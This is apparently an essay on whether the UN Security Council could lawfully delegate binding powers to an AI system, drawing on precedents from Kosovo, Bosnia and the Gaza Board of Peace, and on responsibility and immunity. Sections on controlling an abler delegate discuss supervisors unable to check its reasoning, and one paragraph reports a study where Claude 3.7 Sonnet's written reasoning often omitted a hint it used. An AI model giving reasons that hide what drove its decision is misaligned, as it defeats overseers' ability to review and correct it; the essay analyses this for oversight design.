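Sarooshi and Erika de Wet, in *The Chapter VII Powers of the United Nations Security Council* (2004), arrive at much the same conditions for a lawful delegation:

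1. The Council cannot give what it does not have.
2. It cannot give away the finding under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace.
3. It has to state clearly which power it is handing over, and for what purpose.
4. It has to keep overall authority and control over how the delegate uses the power.

The rule against giving what one does not have comes from property law, where the buyer of a stolen horse does not become its owner. If Happold and Elberling are right that the Council may not make general law, then clause (D) fails under this rule, because the Council would be delegating a power it never had. The limits on the Council's power also bind its delegate, so an order that the Council could not lawfully give would still be unlawful if an AI gave it.

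States gave the power to find a threat to the peace under Article 39 to the fifteen governments on the Security Council, acting under a particular voting rule. A delegate with that power could enlarge its own mandate whenever it liked. A monitor that checks a fixed limit never needs the power, but a governing AI would need it quite often. For example, if it extended its rules from data centres to laboratories that make synthetic DNA, it would be deciding that those laboratories endangered the peace, even if it didn't call that an Article 39 finding.

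Resolution 678 shows why clarity matters. It authorized force to free Kuwait and also "to restore international peace and security in the area", with no end date. In 2003 the United States and Britain relied partly on those words to justify invading Iraq, more than twelve years after the Council adopted them for another war. Most international lawyers rejected the argument, but the drafting had made it possible. Clause (C) is even vaguer because it mentions no purpose.

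The most useful case on control comes from outside the UN. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and in 1958 the European Court of Justice annulled it. The court held that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers if someone can check their use against objective standards, but not a wide discretion. With a wide discretion, the delegate's choices replace the authority's own, and responsibility actually passes to the delegate.

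In 2014 the same court took a slightly less strict view. Britain had challenged a European Union agency's power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency, and the court upheld the power because the legislation listed the circumstances in which the agency could act and courts could review what it did. Neither judgment binds the UN, but *Behrami and Saramati* cites the Meroni case, and the two European rulings give a fair idea of how a judge might distinguish an administrator from a ruler.

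These conditions deserve some scepticism. No court has struck down a delegation by the Security Council, and the conditions come largely from scholars who would like the Council to have limits. Governments have tolerated loose grants of power for decades. *Authority without accountability?*, an article on the Council's practice of authorising force, finds only "a certain deficit" in its accountability. The conditions are probably best understood as arguments that a state would use to refuse an order, and that other states would take seriously.

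### *Behrami and Saramati*

The fullest judicial treatment of Council control came from two cases about events in Kosovo. In 1999, Resolution 1244 put the territory under UN administration and authorised KFOR, a NATO-led force, to keep it secure. In March 2000, some boys found undetonated cluster bombs from NATO's air campaign. One boy died and another was seriously injured. Their family brought a case against France, whose troops were in charge of the area. In the other case, Ruzhdi Saramati complained that KFOR had detained him without access to a court.

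The European Court of Human Rights first found that the UN mission was responsible for clearing the bombs and KFOR for detention. The mission was a subsidiary organ of the UN, so its failures counted as the UN's. KFOR was not a UN organ, so the Court had to decide whether a NATO commander's order could count as an act of the UN. It held that this depended on whether the Council had "retained ultimate authority and control so that operational command only was delegated".

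The Court decided that it had, for five reasons:

- Chapter VII allowed the Council to delegate to states and organisations.
- The power to provide security was one that the Council could delegate.
- The Council had delegated it expressly and in advance.
- Resolution 1244 set out the objectives, the roles and the means precisely enough.
- The leaders of the force had to report to the Council.

The detention was therefore the UN's act. The UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the European Court of Human Rights declared both cases inadmissible, as its *Annual Report 2007* records. The Court never decided whether Saramati's detention had been lawful.

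Critics thought this was control in name only. Nothing in the decision suggests that the Council had heard of Saramati, had approved the detention rules or could give orders to KFOR's commander. One document before the Court described the link between the Council and NATO's governing body as "Consultation/Interaction". The countries that lent troops kept the power to discipline them and could withdraw them at any moment. The UN's own legal experts, the International Law Commission, had proposed a different test for troops that a state lends to an organisation. The test was who in fact had effective control over the conduct in question, and here that was NATO.

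Sorathia (2011) objects that the Court in *Behrami v. France* "conflated" whether the Council may lend a power (delegation) with who is responsible for a particular act (attribution). If this is right, the decision is harder to use for clause (C), because the Court only needed to decide attribution. The Court also said that it was not its role to define the Charter's meaning authoritatively, and it looked only for a "plausible basis" in the Charter.

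According to *What's Wrong with Behrami and Saramati*, British courts later followed the decision in two cases despite the "severe censure" it had received. But in 2011 the European Court reached the opposite result in the case of Hilal Al-Jedda, whom British troops had held in Iraq for about three years without charge. The Council had authorised the multinational force there, and the United States had to report on the force's progress at least every six months. The Court nevertheless found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control over the troops, so Britain was responsible.

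If the 2007 test is the law, the sponsors of a governing AI could largely satisfy it simply by writing the AI's objectives and a twice-yearly reporting duty into the resolution. The original model resolution sets no objectives and requires no reports. After the Iraq case, a reporting duty alone looks unlikely to be enough.

### The High Representative in Bosnia

KFOR commanded soldiers and detained people, but it did not write a country's laws. The best precedent for that is the High Representative in Sarajevo. Annex 10 of the Dayton peace agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, created the position to oversee the civilian side of the peace. The Council endorsed the arrangement under Chapter VII in resolution 1031. Sicilianos (2019), in *L'administration territoriale par les Nations Unies*, calls it a supervisory regime, because Bosnian authorities kept their usual powers and the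 High Representative worked alongside them. In Kosovo and East Timor, by contrast, the UN took the government's place.

Annex 10 made the High Representative "the final authority in theater" on how to interpret the annex, but did not mention making laws. Bosnia's politicians blocked one another, and in December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organisations that backs the peace agreement, met in Bonn. It welcomed the High Representative's intention to treat this authority over interpretation as a power to make binding decisions and remove obstructive officials. These are called the Bonn powers, and the Security Council supported them in later resolutions.

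High Representatives later imposed a national flag, a citizenship law and a state border service. In 2001 one of them dismissed an elected member of the country's three-person presidency. In 2004 another dismissed about sixty officials in one day.

Some of the dismissed officials complained to the European Court of Human Rights in *Berić* (2007). The Court applied its Kosovo reasoning, held that the High Representative was using lawfully delegated Chapter VII powers, and declared the cases inadmissible because his acts were attributable to the UN. This holding strongly supports clause (C), because the High Representative was outside the UN and his decisions bound a state. However, Bosnia had signed the Dayton agreement, so the Council was strengthening a power that the parties had accepted at least in outline. Clause (C) would bind 193 states without such an agreement.

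The High Representative's mandate also grew much further than the Yugoslavia tribunal's. Within two years, a power to interpret became a power to legislate, and the governments that were supposed to supervise the High Representative encouraged the change. They had decent reasons, and many Bosnians approved.

A dispute then arose over who had appointed the delegate. In May 2021 the Peace Implementation Council's steering board chose Christian Schmidt, a former German minister, as High Representative over Russia's objection. The Security Council had endorsed his predecessors. In July Russia and China proposed a resolution that would have accepted Schmidt for one year and then closed the office. Only they voted for it, and the other thirteen members abstained. Schmidt took office in August without the Council's endorsement.

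Russia and the leaders of Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb part of Bosnia, argued that Schmidt therefore had no authority. His supporters replied that the steering board's choice was enough. Annex 10 requires only that the appointment be consistent with the relevant Council resolutions, so both sides could cite it.

The dispute over Schmidt's appointment led Republika Srpska to pass a law in 2023 against publishing his decisions in its official gazette. Schmidt annulled the law and used his own disputed authority to make it a crime to disobey him. In February 2025 a Bosnian court sentenced Milorad Dodik, Republika Srpska's president, to a year in prison and a six-year ban from office for defying Schmidt's decisions. An appeal court upheld the sentence that August.

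Clause (B) could lead to a similar dispute because it does not name the system that will make the decisions or specify who chooses it. The dispute could also recur whenever the developer replaces the AI model, which might happen every few months, whereas a new High Representative takes office only every few years. If the Council approves one version and an engineer installs the next, a state that dislikes an order can argue that the Council never gave the new version any power.

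### The Board of Peace

The UN Security Council's boldest recent grant of power to an outside body is *Resolution 2803* (2025), on Gaza. It endorses President Donald Trump's plan to end the war there and "welcomes" a Board of Peace as a transitional administration. Under the annexed plan, Trump will chair the Board. The Board may set up entities to govern Gaza, rebuild it, deliver services and manage movement in and out, and may carry out "any such additional tasks as may be necessary" for the plan. It may work with participating states to establish an armed stabilisation force. The authority lasts until 31 December 2027, and the Council asked for a written report every six months.

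The Council adopted the resolution on 17 November 2025 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025), China called the text "vague and unclear" about the Board's structure and terms of reference, and Slovenia, which voted in favour, also asked for clear terms. Russia feared the resolution would become a "fig leaf" for American and Israeli experiments. Panama answered that "the perfect is the enemy of the good", and many others evidently agreed, because they did not want to risk the ceasefire.

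#### Its legal basis

Resolution 2803 never mentions Chapter VII, and it finds a threat to "regional" peace where the usual phrase is "international". Marc Weller, in Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803* (2025), explains that a country in the region seems to have resisted a clear use of Chapter VII, and that the drafters deliberately left the legal basis unclear. He still thinks the Council used Chapter VII, because it allowed the force "to use all necessary measures", and no other part of the Charter lets the Council do that.

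A contributor to The Nation (2025) took the omission to mean that the Council had not authorised force. I think Weller's reading is stronger. The Charter does not require the formula, and Security Council Report had concluded in 2008 that an express reference to Chapter VII is not essential. The model resolution invokes Chapter VII, so it would avoid this problem.

More important for clause (C), the Council "decides" how long the Board's authority lasts but only "calls upon" states to recognise the Board's acts and work with it. The Board therefore has wide power inside Gaza but cannot give a government a binding order. Anyone who cites resolution 2803 as a precedent for clause (C) has to explain why the Council left out that power even in its most generous delegation.

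#### Whether the Council kept control

Southey (2025), in *The Security Council as Architect*, applies the law of delegation to the Board. The UN missions in Kosovo and East Timor were subsidiary organs that answered to the Secretary-General and the Council. The Board, by contrast, is outside the UN, and its chairman is the head of state of a permanent member, which Southey calls "an arrangement without precedent in UN practice". The resolution sets no criteria for choosing the other members and provides no mechanism for UN oversight. In Southey's view, this strains the principle that the Council must supervise what it delegates.

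The Board's charter followed in January 2026 and drew sharper criticism. Ayesha Naz examines it article by article in *A Veto You Can't See* (JURIST, 2026). The charter names Trump personally as chairman, with no fixed term. He invites the members, approves the Board's decisions, chooses his successor and has final authority to interpret the charter. Naz concludes that the Board answers only to its chairman, and wants the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether the Council may empower such a body.

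The charter also reaches far beyond Gaza. IRIS's *The Board of Peace's "creative ambiguities"* (2026) points out that the charter never mentions Gaza, and Moitra's *The Charter of the Board of Peace* (2026) contrasts this breadth with the purely transitional body that the Council had in mind. Outside Gaza, the Board can rely only on the consent of the states that join it, because the Council gave it no authority there.

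Other lawyers are less critical of the Board. Dumitriu, a former UN diplomat whose talk Digital Watch summarised, treats it as both an international organisation in its own right and a mechanism to which the Council delegated enforcement. The Policy Center for the New South's *Legalized Power* (2026) accepts that the Board has "derivative legality" but calls its foundation constitutionally fragile. A separate objection, that the resolution violates the Palestinians' right of self-determination, concerns the limits on the Council itself and would apply even if the Council supervised the Board closely.

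The Board would probably pass the 2007 test for Gaza. The Council gave it a list of tasks, though a loose one, asked for reports, and set an expiry date, which KFOR never had. The Board might well fail under the approach the European Court took to Iraq in 2011, because the Council neither directs it nor appears to want to. The same institution could therefore pass one test and fail the other, which suggests that the law is unsettled.

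According to JURIST, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee in June 2026 that the administration would turn the Board from an international organisation into a non-governmental one. The Council's authorisation does not provide for such a change in the delegate. Clause (C) has the same gap, and a software update can change an AI more thoroughly than a new legal form changes a committee.

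#### How it stands in late 2026

The Board has had little chance to abuse its power. *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse* (Lee and Amiri, 2026) describes the Board's second report to the Council, of 17 November. The Board reported that Israel had still not let its Palestinian administration start work in Gaza, or taken the decisions needed for a police force. It also reported that both sides were breaking their commitments, and asked the Council to put pressure on them. *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas* (Cornwell, 2026) adds that the wider plan had effectively stalled soon after the ceasefire began.

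Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's envoy for Gaza, briefed the Council in person on 30 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments* reports that Israel had signed an agreement on the status of the stabilisation force the day before, but that Mladenov gave no date for the force's arrival. He also said that the Palestinian factions' July agreement to disarm had yet to be tested.

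The reporting duty has produced more candor than critics expected. Shah (2026), in *The Board of Peace*, complained that the first report, in May, lacked detail on the Board's plans. The second report was frank about failure and blamed Israel as well as Hamas, although the chairman is Israel's closest ally. But the Board had a reason to be frank, because it needed the Council's help. A delegate that can already enforce its decisions has less reason to tell its supervisors that things are going badly.

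### Monitor, administrator and ruler

The Lockerbie affair could serve as a precedent for a monitor whose factual reports trigger consequences the Council has set in advance. The Council had imposed sanctions on Libya after bombs destroyed an American airliner over Scotland in 1988 and a French one over Niger in 1989. In 1998 it decided to suspend the sanctions as soon as the Secretary-General reported that the two Lockerbie suspects had arrived in the Netherlands for trial and that Libya had satisfied the French courts. Kofi Annan made that report in April 1999, and the suspension took effect at once, without another vote.

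An AI that determined whether a data centre had exceeded a fixed limit would do a similar job. Its finding would bind states, but it would involve little policy judgment, and an inspector could check it against the machines in the building. This version of clause (C) would probably satisfy Sarooshi and de Wet if it stated the task clearly and included a way to correct errors. Lawyers would then question whether a non-human may make the finding.

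The administrator is harder to justify, because the Council has usually kept decisions about penalties to itself. Its sanctions committees can blacklist people, but each committee consists of all fifteen Council members and normally works by consensus, so the committees offer weak support for delegating to an independent administrator.

Narrower drafting could still make the delegation lawful. "A ban of up to a year" leaves the AI to weigh a country's motives, its record and the effect on its economy. The AI would have much less discretion under a schedule that set a ban of three months for exceeding the limit by a tenth and six months for exceeding it by half, and ended the ban as soon as the operator shut down the excess capacity. Its power would then resemble the short-selling power that the European Court of Justice upheld in 2014. The more the annex specifies, the safer the delegation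 becomes, but an annex that specified everything would leave the AI with only calculations to perform.

A governing AI would fail nearly every condition for lawful delegation. Besides the doubts about general law and the Article 39 finding, a mandate to make any rule for all states sets no objective to measure those rules against. Even the undemanding 2007 test required the Council to define objectives, roles and means. The only real precedent for a delegate that legislates is in Bosnia, where the power covered one country, under a peace agreement that country had signed.

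The Council could legally repeal any rule it disliked, unless a permanent member blocked the repeal. But the right to repeal can't be enough to justify a delegation, because the other conditions would then be unnecessary and the Council could delegate anything.

### Control over an abler delegate

Suppose an AI monitor examines forty million electricity readings one night and concludes that France has broken the limit on computing power. By morning a ban on chip exports to France is in force. The ambassadors on the Council can overrule the AI that afternoon, but they have no idea whether they should, because the explanation they receive would take a specialist four months to read.

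The literature on delegation does not settle whether the Council has kept overall control, because it was written with generals and officials in mind. *Agent permeability, principal delegation and the European Court of Human Rights* (Hawkins and Jacoby, 2007) defines delegation as "a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent". That definition fits either answer, because a condition can be something the principal is entitled to enforce or something it is able to enforce.

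The case for a formal right is stronger than it sounds. People delegate largely because the delegate knows more than they do, and they can still dismiss the delegate, as a patient can dismiss a surgeon without being able to operate. Council members could not have planned KFOR's patrols or judged the forensic evidence at the Yugoslavia tribunal, and nobody thought the mandates unlawful for that reason. In *Behrami and Saramati* the Court looked at what the Council had reserved to itself and held that the Council need not command an operation directly. It did not ask how well Council members had understood the operation.

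This reading also gives states more certainty. A state such as France needs to know right away whether an order binds it. If that depended on how well the fifteen delegations had understood the AI's reasoning, any government that disliked an order would claim they hadn't understood it, and a court could not easily prove otherwise. Whether the Council has a right to overrule the AI can be checked by reading the resolution.

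The purpose of the rule supports requiring a real ability to overrule. The Court wanted delegations limited so that collective security would stay as centralised as the Charter requires. If the Council can vote to overrule a decision but can never tell when it should, the power to decide has passed to the delegate, as the European judges feared in the Meroni case. The Iraq judgment also supports this reading, because the Court there considered what was happening in practice as well as the wording of the resolutions.

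Delegation to humans also had unwritten safeguards. When a NATO general reported to the Council, its members could check the report by asking their own generals, reading the newspapers or listening to a detainee's lawyer. The Court considered it an added safeguard that KFOR's reports went through the Secretary-General. If an AI system outperforms every available expert, its supervisors may have only another AI's output to compare its reports with. The second system may share the first's faults, particularly if one company trained both.

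The company that develops the AI poses a separate problem. Hawkins and Jacoby study how an agent's openness to interested third parties affects its principal's control. An AI's developer is a third party with closer access to the agent than any lobbyist, because it chooses the training data, repairs faults and ships updates. The Council might keep every formal right over the AI and still depend on the company to exercise them.

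The AI's speed and the Council's dependence on it further weaken, in practice, the Council's formal right to reverse orders or end the mandate. The AI could issue hundreds of orders between two Council meetings. Reversing an import ban after six months would not recover the work a laboratory lost in that time, and reversing an order to destroy chips would not bring them back. After ten years, the inspectors who used to do the monitoring will have retired, so the Council could still end the mandate but would then have no monitoring at all.

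The formal reading is probably the more accurate description of what courts have required so far. I doubt it would survive a serious challenge to a governing AI, because it worked tolerably only while supervisors could usually find out what the delegate was doing and why. But requiring the Council to understand everything would be too strict, and would also rule out some human experts. It would be more sensible to require that people the Council trusts can check a decision by their own means, in time to stop it.

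People can check some of the AI's decisions without following its reasoning, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An inspector can confirm that a warehouse near Lyon contains undeclared chips by going there, without retracing the AI's analysis of forty million readings. Inspectors could check an AI administrator's decisions in much the same way if a schedule fixed the penalties, but they could not check an AI ruler's, because no site visit can confirm that a licensing rule will be good for 193 countries over the next twenty years.

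A version of clause (C) on these lines might read:

*(C) Decides that all States shall carry out those decisions of the body that apply the measures in the annex; that each decision shall take effect thirty days after the body publishes its evidence; that human inspectors appointed by the Council, with their own access to the sites concerned, shall suspend any decision they cannot confirm; and that no new version of the AI system shall take decisions until the Council has approved it;*

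An illegal training run that needs only twenty days could finish before the thirty days are up, so the sponsors would want an exception for emergencies, and the AI would presumably be the first to declare one. If the inspectors suspend whatever they cannot confirm, the AI can act only on conclusions that people can check, and the sponsors lose the ability to act when it detects something that no inspector could.

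## Whether a machine can hold the power

The Council may be able to create the body in clause (B) and delegate some power to it, but the clause gives an AI system the job that judges, generals and a High Representative did in the precedents. No general rule of international law expressly reserves public decisions for human beings. The Charter's rules on UN staff come closest, and a growing number of leaders say that people must stay in control of AI. How much of an obstacle the staff rules or these statements are depends on what the AI does inside the body.

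### Two designs

In one design, human officials use the AI and adopt its conclusions. For example, the Council might appoint three commissioners, and the AI would send them a draft order with the supporting evidence. The order would bind states because the commissioners signed it. This is not legally new. Ministers already sign documents that civil servants have written, often with the help of software, and the power still belongs to the minister.

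In the other design, the AI is the organ, and its orders have legal force as soon as it issues them, without anyone's signature. The original clause (B) describes this design.

When an AI drafts orders and human commissioners sign them, it can be hard to tell in practice who is deciding. If the AI drafts 400 orders in an eight-hour day, the commissioners have 72 seconds for each. The European Court of Justice considered a similar problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose software scores how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. European data-protection law does not bind the UN, but a state that objected to an order could use the same reasoning and ask how often the commissioners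 had refused one. If they had signed 30,000 orders and refused none, their signatures would do little to help the resolution's sponsors show that people were making the decisions.

### Human office-holders in the Charter

Articles 7 and 29 of the United Nations Charter provide for subsidiary organs without specifying who sits in them. By contrast, the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which is annexed to the Charter, requires judges to be "persons of high moral character", and the Council used the same words for the judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal. A sponsor could argue that drafters who wanted to require a human office-holder did so explicitly. An opponent could reply that nobody needed to in 1945, because there was no alternative to a human. Neither argument is strong, but Article 29 leaves the choice of organs to the Council, and the tribunal's judges in *Tadić* did not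 treat novelty as an objection, so the text slightly favours the sponsors.

Article 8 of the UN Charter probably does not bar an AI from being the sole member of a UN organ. The article forbids the UN to restrict "the eligibility of men and women to participate in any capacity" in its organs, and opponents could argue that an organ whose only seat belongs to an AI excludes all men and women. But the article exists to open UN posts to women on the same terms as men, and a body with no human posts treats both sexes equally.

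The rules on staff were plainly written with people in mind. Under Article 100, in the United Nations' *Chapter XV*, the Secretary-General and the staff may not take instructions from any government or other outside authority. Article 101 makes "efficiency, competence, and integrity" the paramount consideration in hiring. New staff sign an oath, which the United Nations' *Duties, Obligations and Privileges* describes as a promise to act only in the UN's interests. Under the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), inspectors, special rapporteurs and others who serve the UN without being staff make a similar promise to perform their functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience".

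UN officials must promise to carry out their duties in conscience. A program can print that promise, but it means little unless breaking it could trouble whoever made it. An AI therefore probably cannot be a UN official. It could still produce an organ's decisions, because the rules for officials govern the people who serve the UN and do not require every organ to have human members.

The staff rules are still a useful guide to what the AI would need in place of an oath. A company in California that can retrain the system overnight is an outside authority in the sense of Article 100. To keep the AI independent, the UN would need to hold its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and decide when anyone may change them. The 2002 regulations also bar officials from holding a financial interest in a business that could gain from their position. A human inspector who owned shares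 in OpenAI would have to sell them or stand aside from cases that affected the company. If OpenAI built the monitor, its own product would be checking both OpenAI and its competitors.

### Decisions without a human mind

National courts have already considered whether a computer's output counts as a decision. In 2014 an Australian tax official entered details into a template, and the computer produced a letter telling a taxpayer named Pintarich that a lump sum would settle his account, including interest. He paid it. The tax office then demanded more interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Australia agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and that the official had not gone through one. The dissenting judge thought this did not fit how governments now work.

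A government could make the same argument against clause (C), which obliges states to carry out the body's "decisions", but careful drafting would probably defeat it. Australian migration and social security laws let a minister or senior official arrange for a computer to make certain decisions, and treat the results as the official's own. The Council could likewise provide that the system's output counts as a decision of the body.

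German law is stricter. Since 2017, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion. A monitor could meet that standard, and an administrator that applied a fixed schedule of penalties might too, but a ruler could not because making rules is almost entirely discretionary.

International courts can draw on principles that national legal systems share, but countries differ too much on automation for a general ban on it to count as one. At most, national laws support requiring that a competent authority approve the automation in advance and that the people affected can have the result reviewed.

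### Legal personality

In September 1948 members of a Zionist armed group shot dead Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for such an injury. The Charter did not expressly answer this. The Court first had to decide whether the UN had legal personality, meaning it could hold its own rights and duties, or was just a name for its members acting together.

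The International Court of Justice's opinion *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) starts from the idea that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike, and that their nature depends on "the needs of the community". States had given the UN organs and special tasks, and had promised to assist it and to carry out the Council's decisions. The UN could not do those tasks if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together each time. The Court concluded that the members had given the UN legal personality and the capacity to bring claims. Israel paid $54,628 on one such claim in 1950. The Court added that the UN also has powers the Charter does not mention, if they are essential to its duties.

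A subsidiary organ created under clause (B) would normally act in the UN's name and share its legal personality, and the software inside it would not need legal personality of its own. A red traffic light puts every driver under a legal duty to stop without being a legal person.

The Court recognised the UN's legal personality because the UN could not function without it. An AI can function through the UN, which weakens any argument from the Court's remark about the needs of the community that a system doing such important work should itself be a subject of law. Giving the software personality could even make matters worse, because the UN and the developer could then blame a defendant with no money. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, advised against legal personality for AI in a 2021 recommendation adopted by its 193 members. The recommendation is that responsibility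 should always lie with people or with existing kinds of legal person, such as companies and organisations.

### A wrong order

Suppose an AI administrator concludes from electricity readings that data centres near Santiago have broken the limit on computing power. It orders all states to cut Chile's data centres off from foreign networks and chip supplies for three months. After sixteen days, inspectors find that the extra electricity went to a copper refinery. By then hospitals have lost access to records, banks cannot process payments, and Chile puts its losses at $2 billion.

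#### Who has acted

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) contains the fullest rules on when conduct counts as an organisation's own. Under Article 6, anything an organ or agent does in performing its functions is an act of the organisation. If the AI's orders are issued by a UN subsidiary organ, they are therefore the UN's orders, whatever the legal status of the software. Under Article 8, this generally remains true even if an organ exceeds its authority, provided it acts officially and within the organisation's overall functions.

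If the UN hired a company to run the AI, the company would probably be the UN's agent, so the AI's orders would still be the UN's. In 1949 the International Court of Justice defined an agent as any "person" through whom the UN acts. The International Law Commission later widened this to "person or entity", explaining that organisations "do not act only through natural persons". The Commission almost certainly meant companies and institutions, though a lawyer could stretch the words to cover software.

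Peru and Argentina also acted when they cut the network links. The Commission accepts that a state and an organisation can both be responsible, but the two governments would plead that Article 25 of the Charter obliged them to obey.

Chile also has to show that the UN broke an international obligation, which a mistaken order may not do. The 2011 articles do not cover harm from lawful acts. If the resolution requires states to obey any order the AI gives, the AI could be wrong about the refinery without the UN breaking any rule. Chile's case would be much stronger if the resolution permitted orders only against a state that had in fact exceeded the limit, because an organisation's own rules can create obligations towards its members.

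The 2011 articles are not a treaty. *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations* records that the General Assembly took note of them that December and annexed them to a resolution. The Commission warned that several are based on limited practice, and that their authority would depend on how states and organisations received them. But the basic rule that the UN is responsible for the conduct of its own organs is hardly controversial, and the Secretary-General has accepted it for peacekeeping.

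#### Who pays

Article 31 of the Commission's text requires full reparation. The UN has little money of its own, and under Article 17 of the Charter its members bear its expenses in shares that the General Assembly fixes. Chile's $2 billion in damages would be more than half of the UN's regular budget for 2026, roughly $3.5 billion. If the Assembly used its ordinary scale, the United States would owe 22 per cent of the compensation, China about 20 per cent, and Chile a small part of its own damages.

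Chile probably could not collect directly from the other members. When the International Tin Council, an organisation that propped up the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued the member governments in London and lost. Under the Commission's Article 40, members need only take whatever steps the organisation's rules require so that it can pay.

A settlement has some precedent. In 1965 the UN agreed to pay Belgium $1.5 million for harm that UN forces had done to Belgians in the Congo. But in 1998 the General Assembly capped compensation for deaths and injuries in peacekeeping at $50,000 a person, and it might also want to cap compensation for the AI's mistakes. The UN could try to recover the money from the developer, but the developer would presumably have insisted on a contract that limited its liability.

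#### What immunity covers

A bank in Santiago that sued the UN in a Chilean court over an AI enforcing a Security Council resolution would almost certainly fail. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities protects the organisation from every lawsuit unless it waives its immunity. The convention also requires the UN to provide another way of settling private claims, but this has not always helped victims. In 2010 sewage from a UN base brought cholera to Haiti, and nearly 10,000 people died. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims, saying they would require a review of political and policy matters, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. The bank could expect the UN to refuse its claim on the same grounds.

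Immunity from a lawsuit does not remove the duty to compensate. The International Court of Justice made this distinction in a 1999 opinion about Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert whom companies in Malaysia had sued for defamation. Chile can therefore still press a claim through diplomacy, even if no court is open to it.

Human officials have immunity for their official acts, and under the 2002 regulations only the Secretary-General can waive it. Software is not an official, but the 1946 convention also protects UN property from search and seizure, wherever it is. If the UN owns the servers, a judge in Virginia cannot order the police to take them. If it rents space on a cloud company's servers, that protection is much less certain. The developer, as an ordinary contractor, would usually have no immunity, so the bank might sue it instead. The bank would need the system's records to prove the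 error, but if those records are UN archives, they are inviolable.

#### Reasons and appeal

The Charter does not oblige the Council to give a state reasons for an order, so any right to reasons would have to be in the resolution. An AI can give reasons by setting out the readings, the limit and the calculation, and Chile can then show that the electricity went to a refinery.

An AI's written reasons may not be what produced its decision. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer systems may do better. Human judges also sometimes reach a conclusion first and find arguments for it later, and appeal courts cope by asking whether the stated reasons justify the result. That test works for a finding about a data centre, but less well for a discretionary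 penalty, where good reasons could conceal a tendency to treat small countries more harshly.

Reviewers could test an AI for bias between states in a way they can't test a human official. They could give the same system two files that are identical except that one names Chile and the other France, run each a thousand times and compare the penalties. To allow this, the UN would have to keep every version of the system that had ever issued an order, and reviewers would need enough access to run them. The tests would reveal much less about an AI that governs by making general rules, because there may be no comparable cases to check those rules against.

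A clause (B) that dealt with these problems might read:

*(B) Establishes a subsidiary organ of three commissioners; decides that no order drafted by its AI system shall have effect until two commissioners have examined the evidence and signed the order; that the organ shall keep a working copy of every version of the system for use in appeals; and that the United Nations shall compensate any State for loss caused by an order made in error;*

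### Declarations on human control

A rule that machines may not govern could also come from custom, and the recent declarations on human control might be evidence that states believe such a rule exists. António Guterres has made the broadest ones. In September 2025 he told the Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", according to the United Nations. Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* lists human control over the use of force among Guterres's four priorities for governments. He wanted a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control, but Xinhua reported that in November 2026 he was still asking governments to start negotiating one. If states have not yet agreed a treaty on autonomous weapons, they are unlikely to have tacitly accepted a rule against machines regulating data centres.

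Guterres has applied the principle to civil government too, saying in July 2026 that in high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide" (Global Issues, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, 2026). Commissioners would meet this standard if they really examined each order, but an AI that was itself the organ would not. A Secretary-General cannot make law, however, and Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026.

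The American and Chinese accounts of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 differ on AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), refers more broadly to keeping AI under human control, but presents this as Xi's statement rather than an agreement between the two.

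Heads of state can make a binding agreement orally, but a court would have to know what they had agreed to. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. The agreement also does not suggest that the United States wants a global rule. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump rejected worldwide regulation of AI at about the same time.

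Britain's proposal covers more than weapons. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes the G20 will agree in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use.

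Burnham's principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems, which does not require them to make every decision. A city that lets software issue parking fines still controls the software if officials can cancel a fine or switch the system off. An AI monitor with human inspectors and a working off switch could be compatible with the compact. An AI ruler would be much harder to reconcile with it, particularly because Burnham also said that elected governments must shape AI's future.

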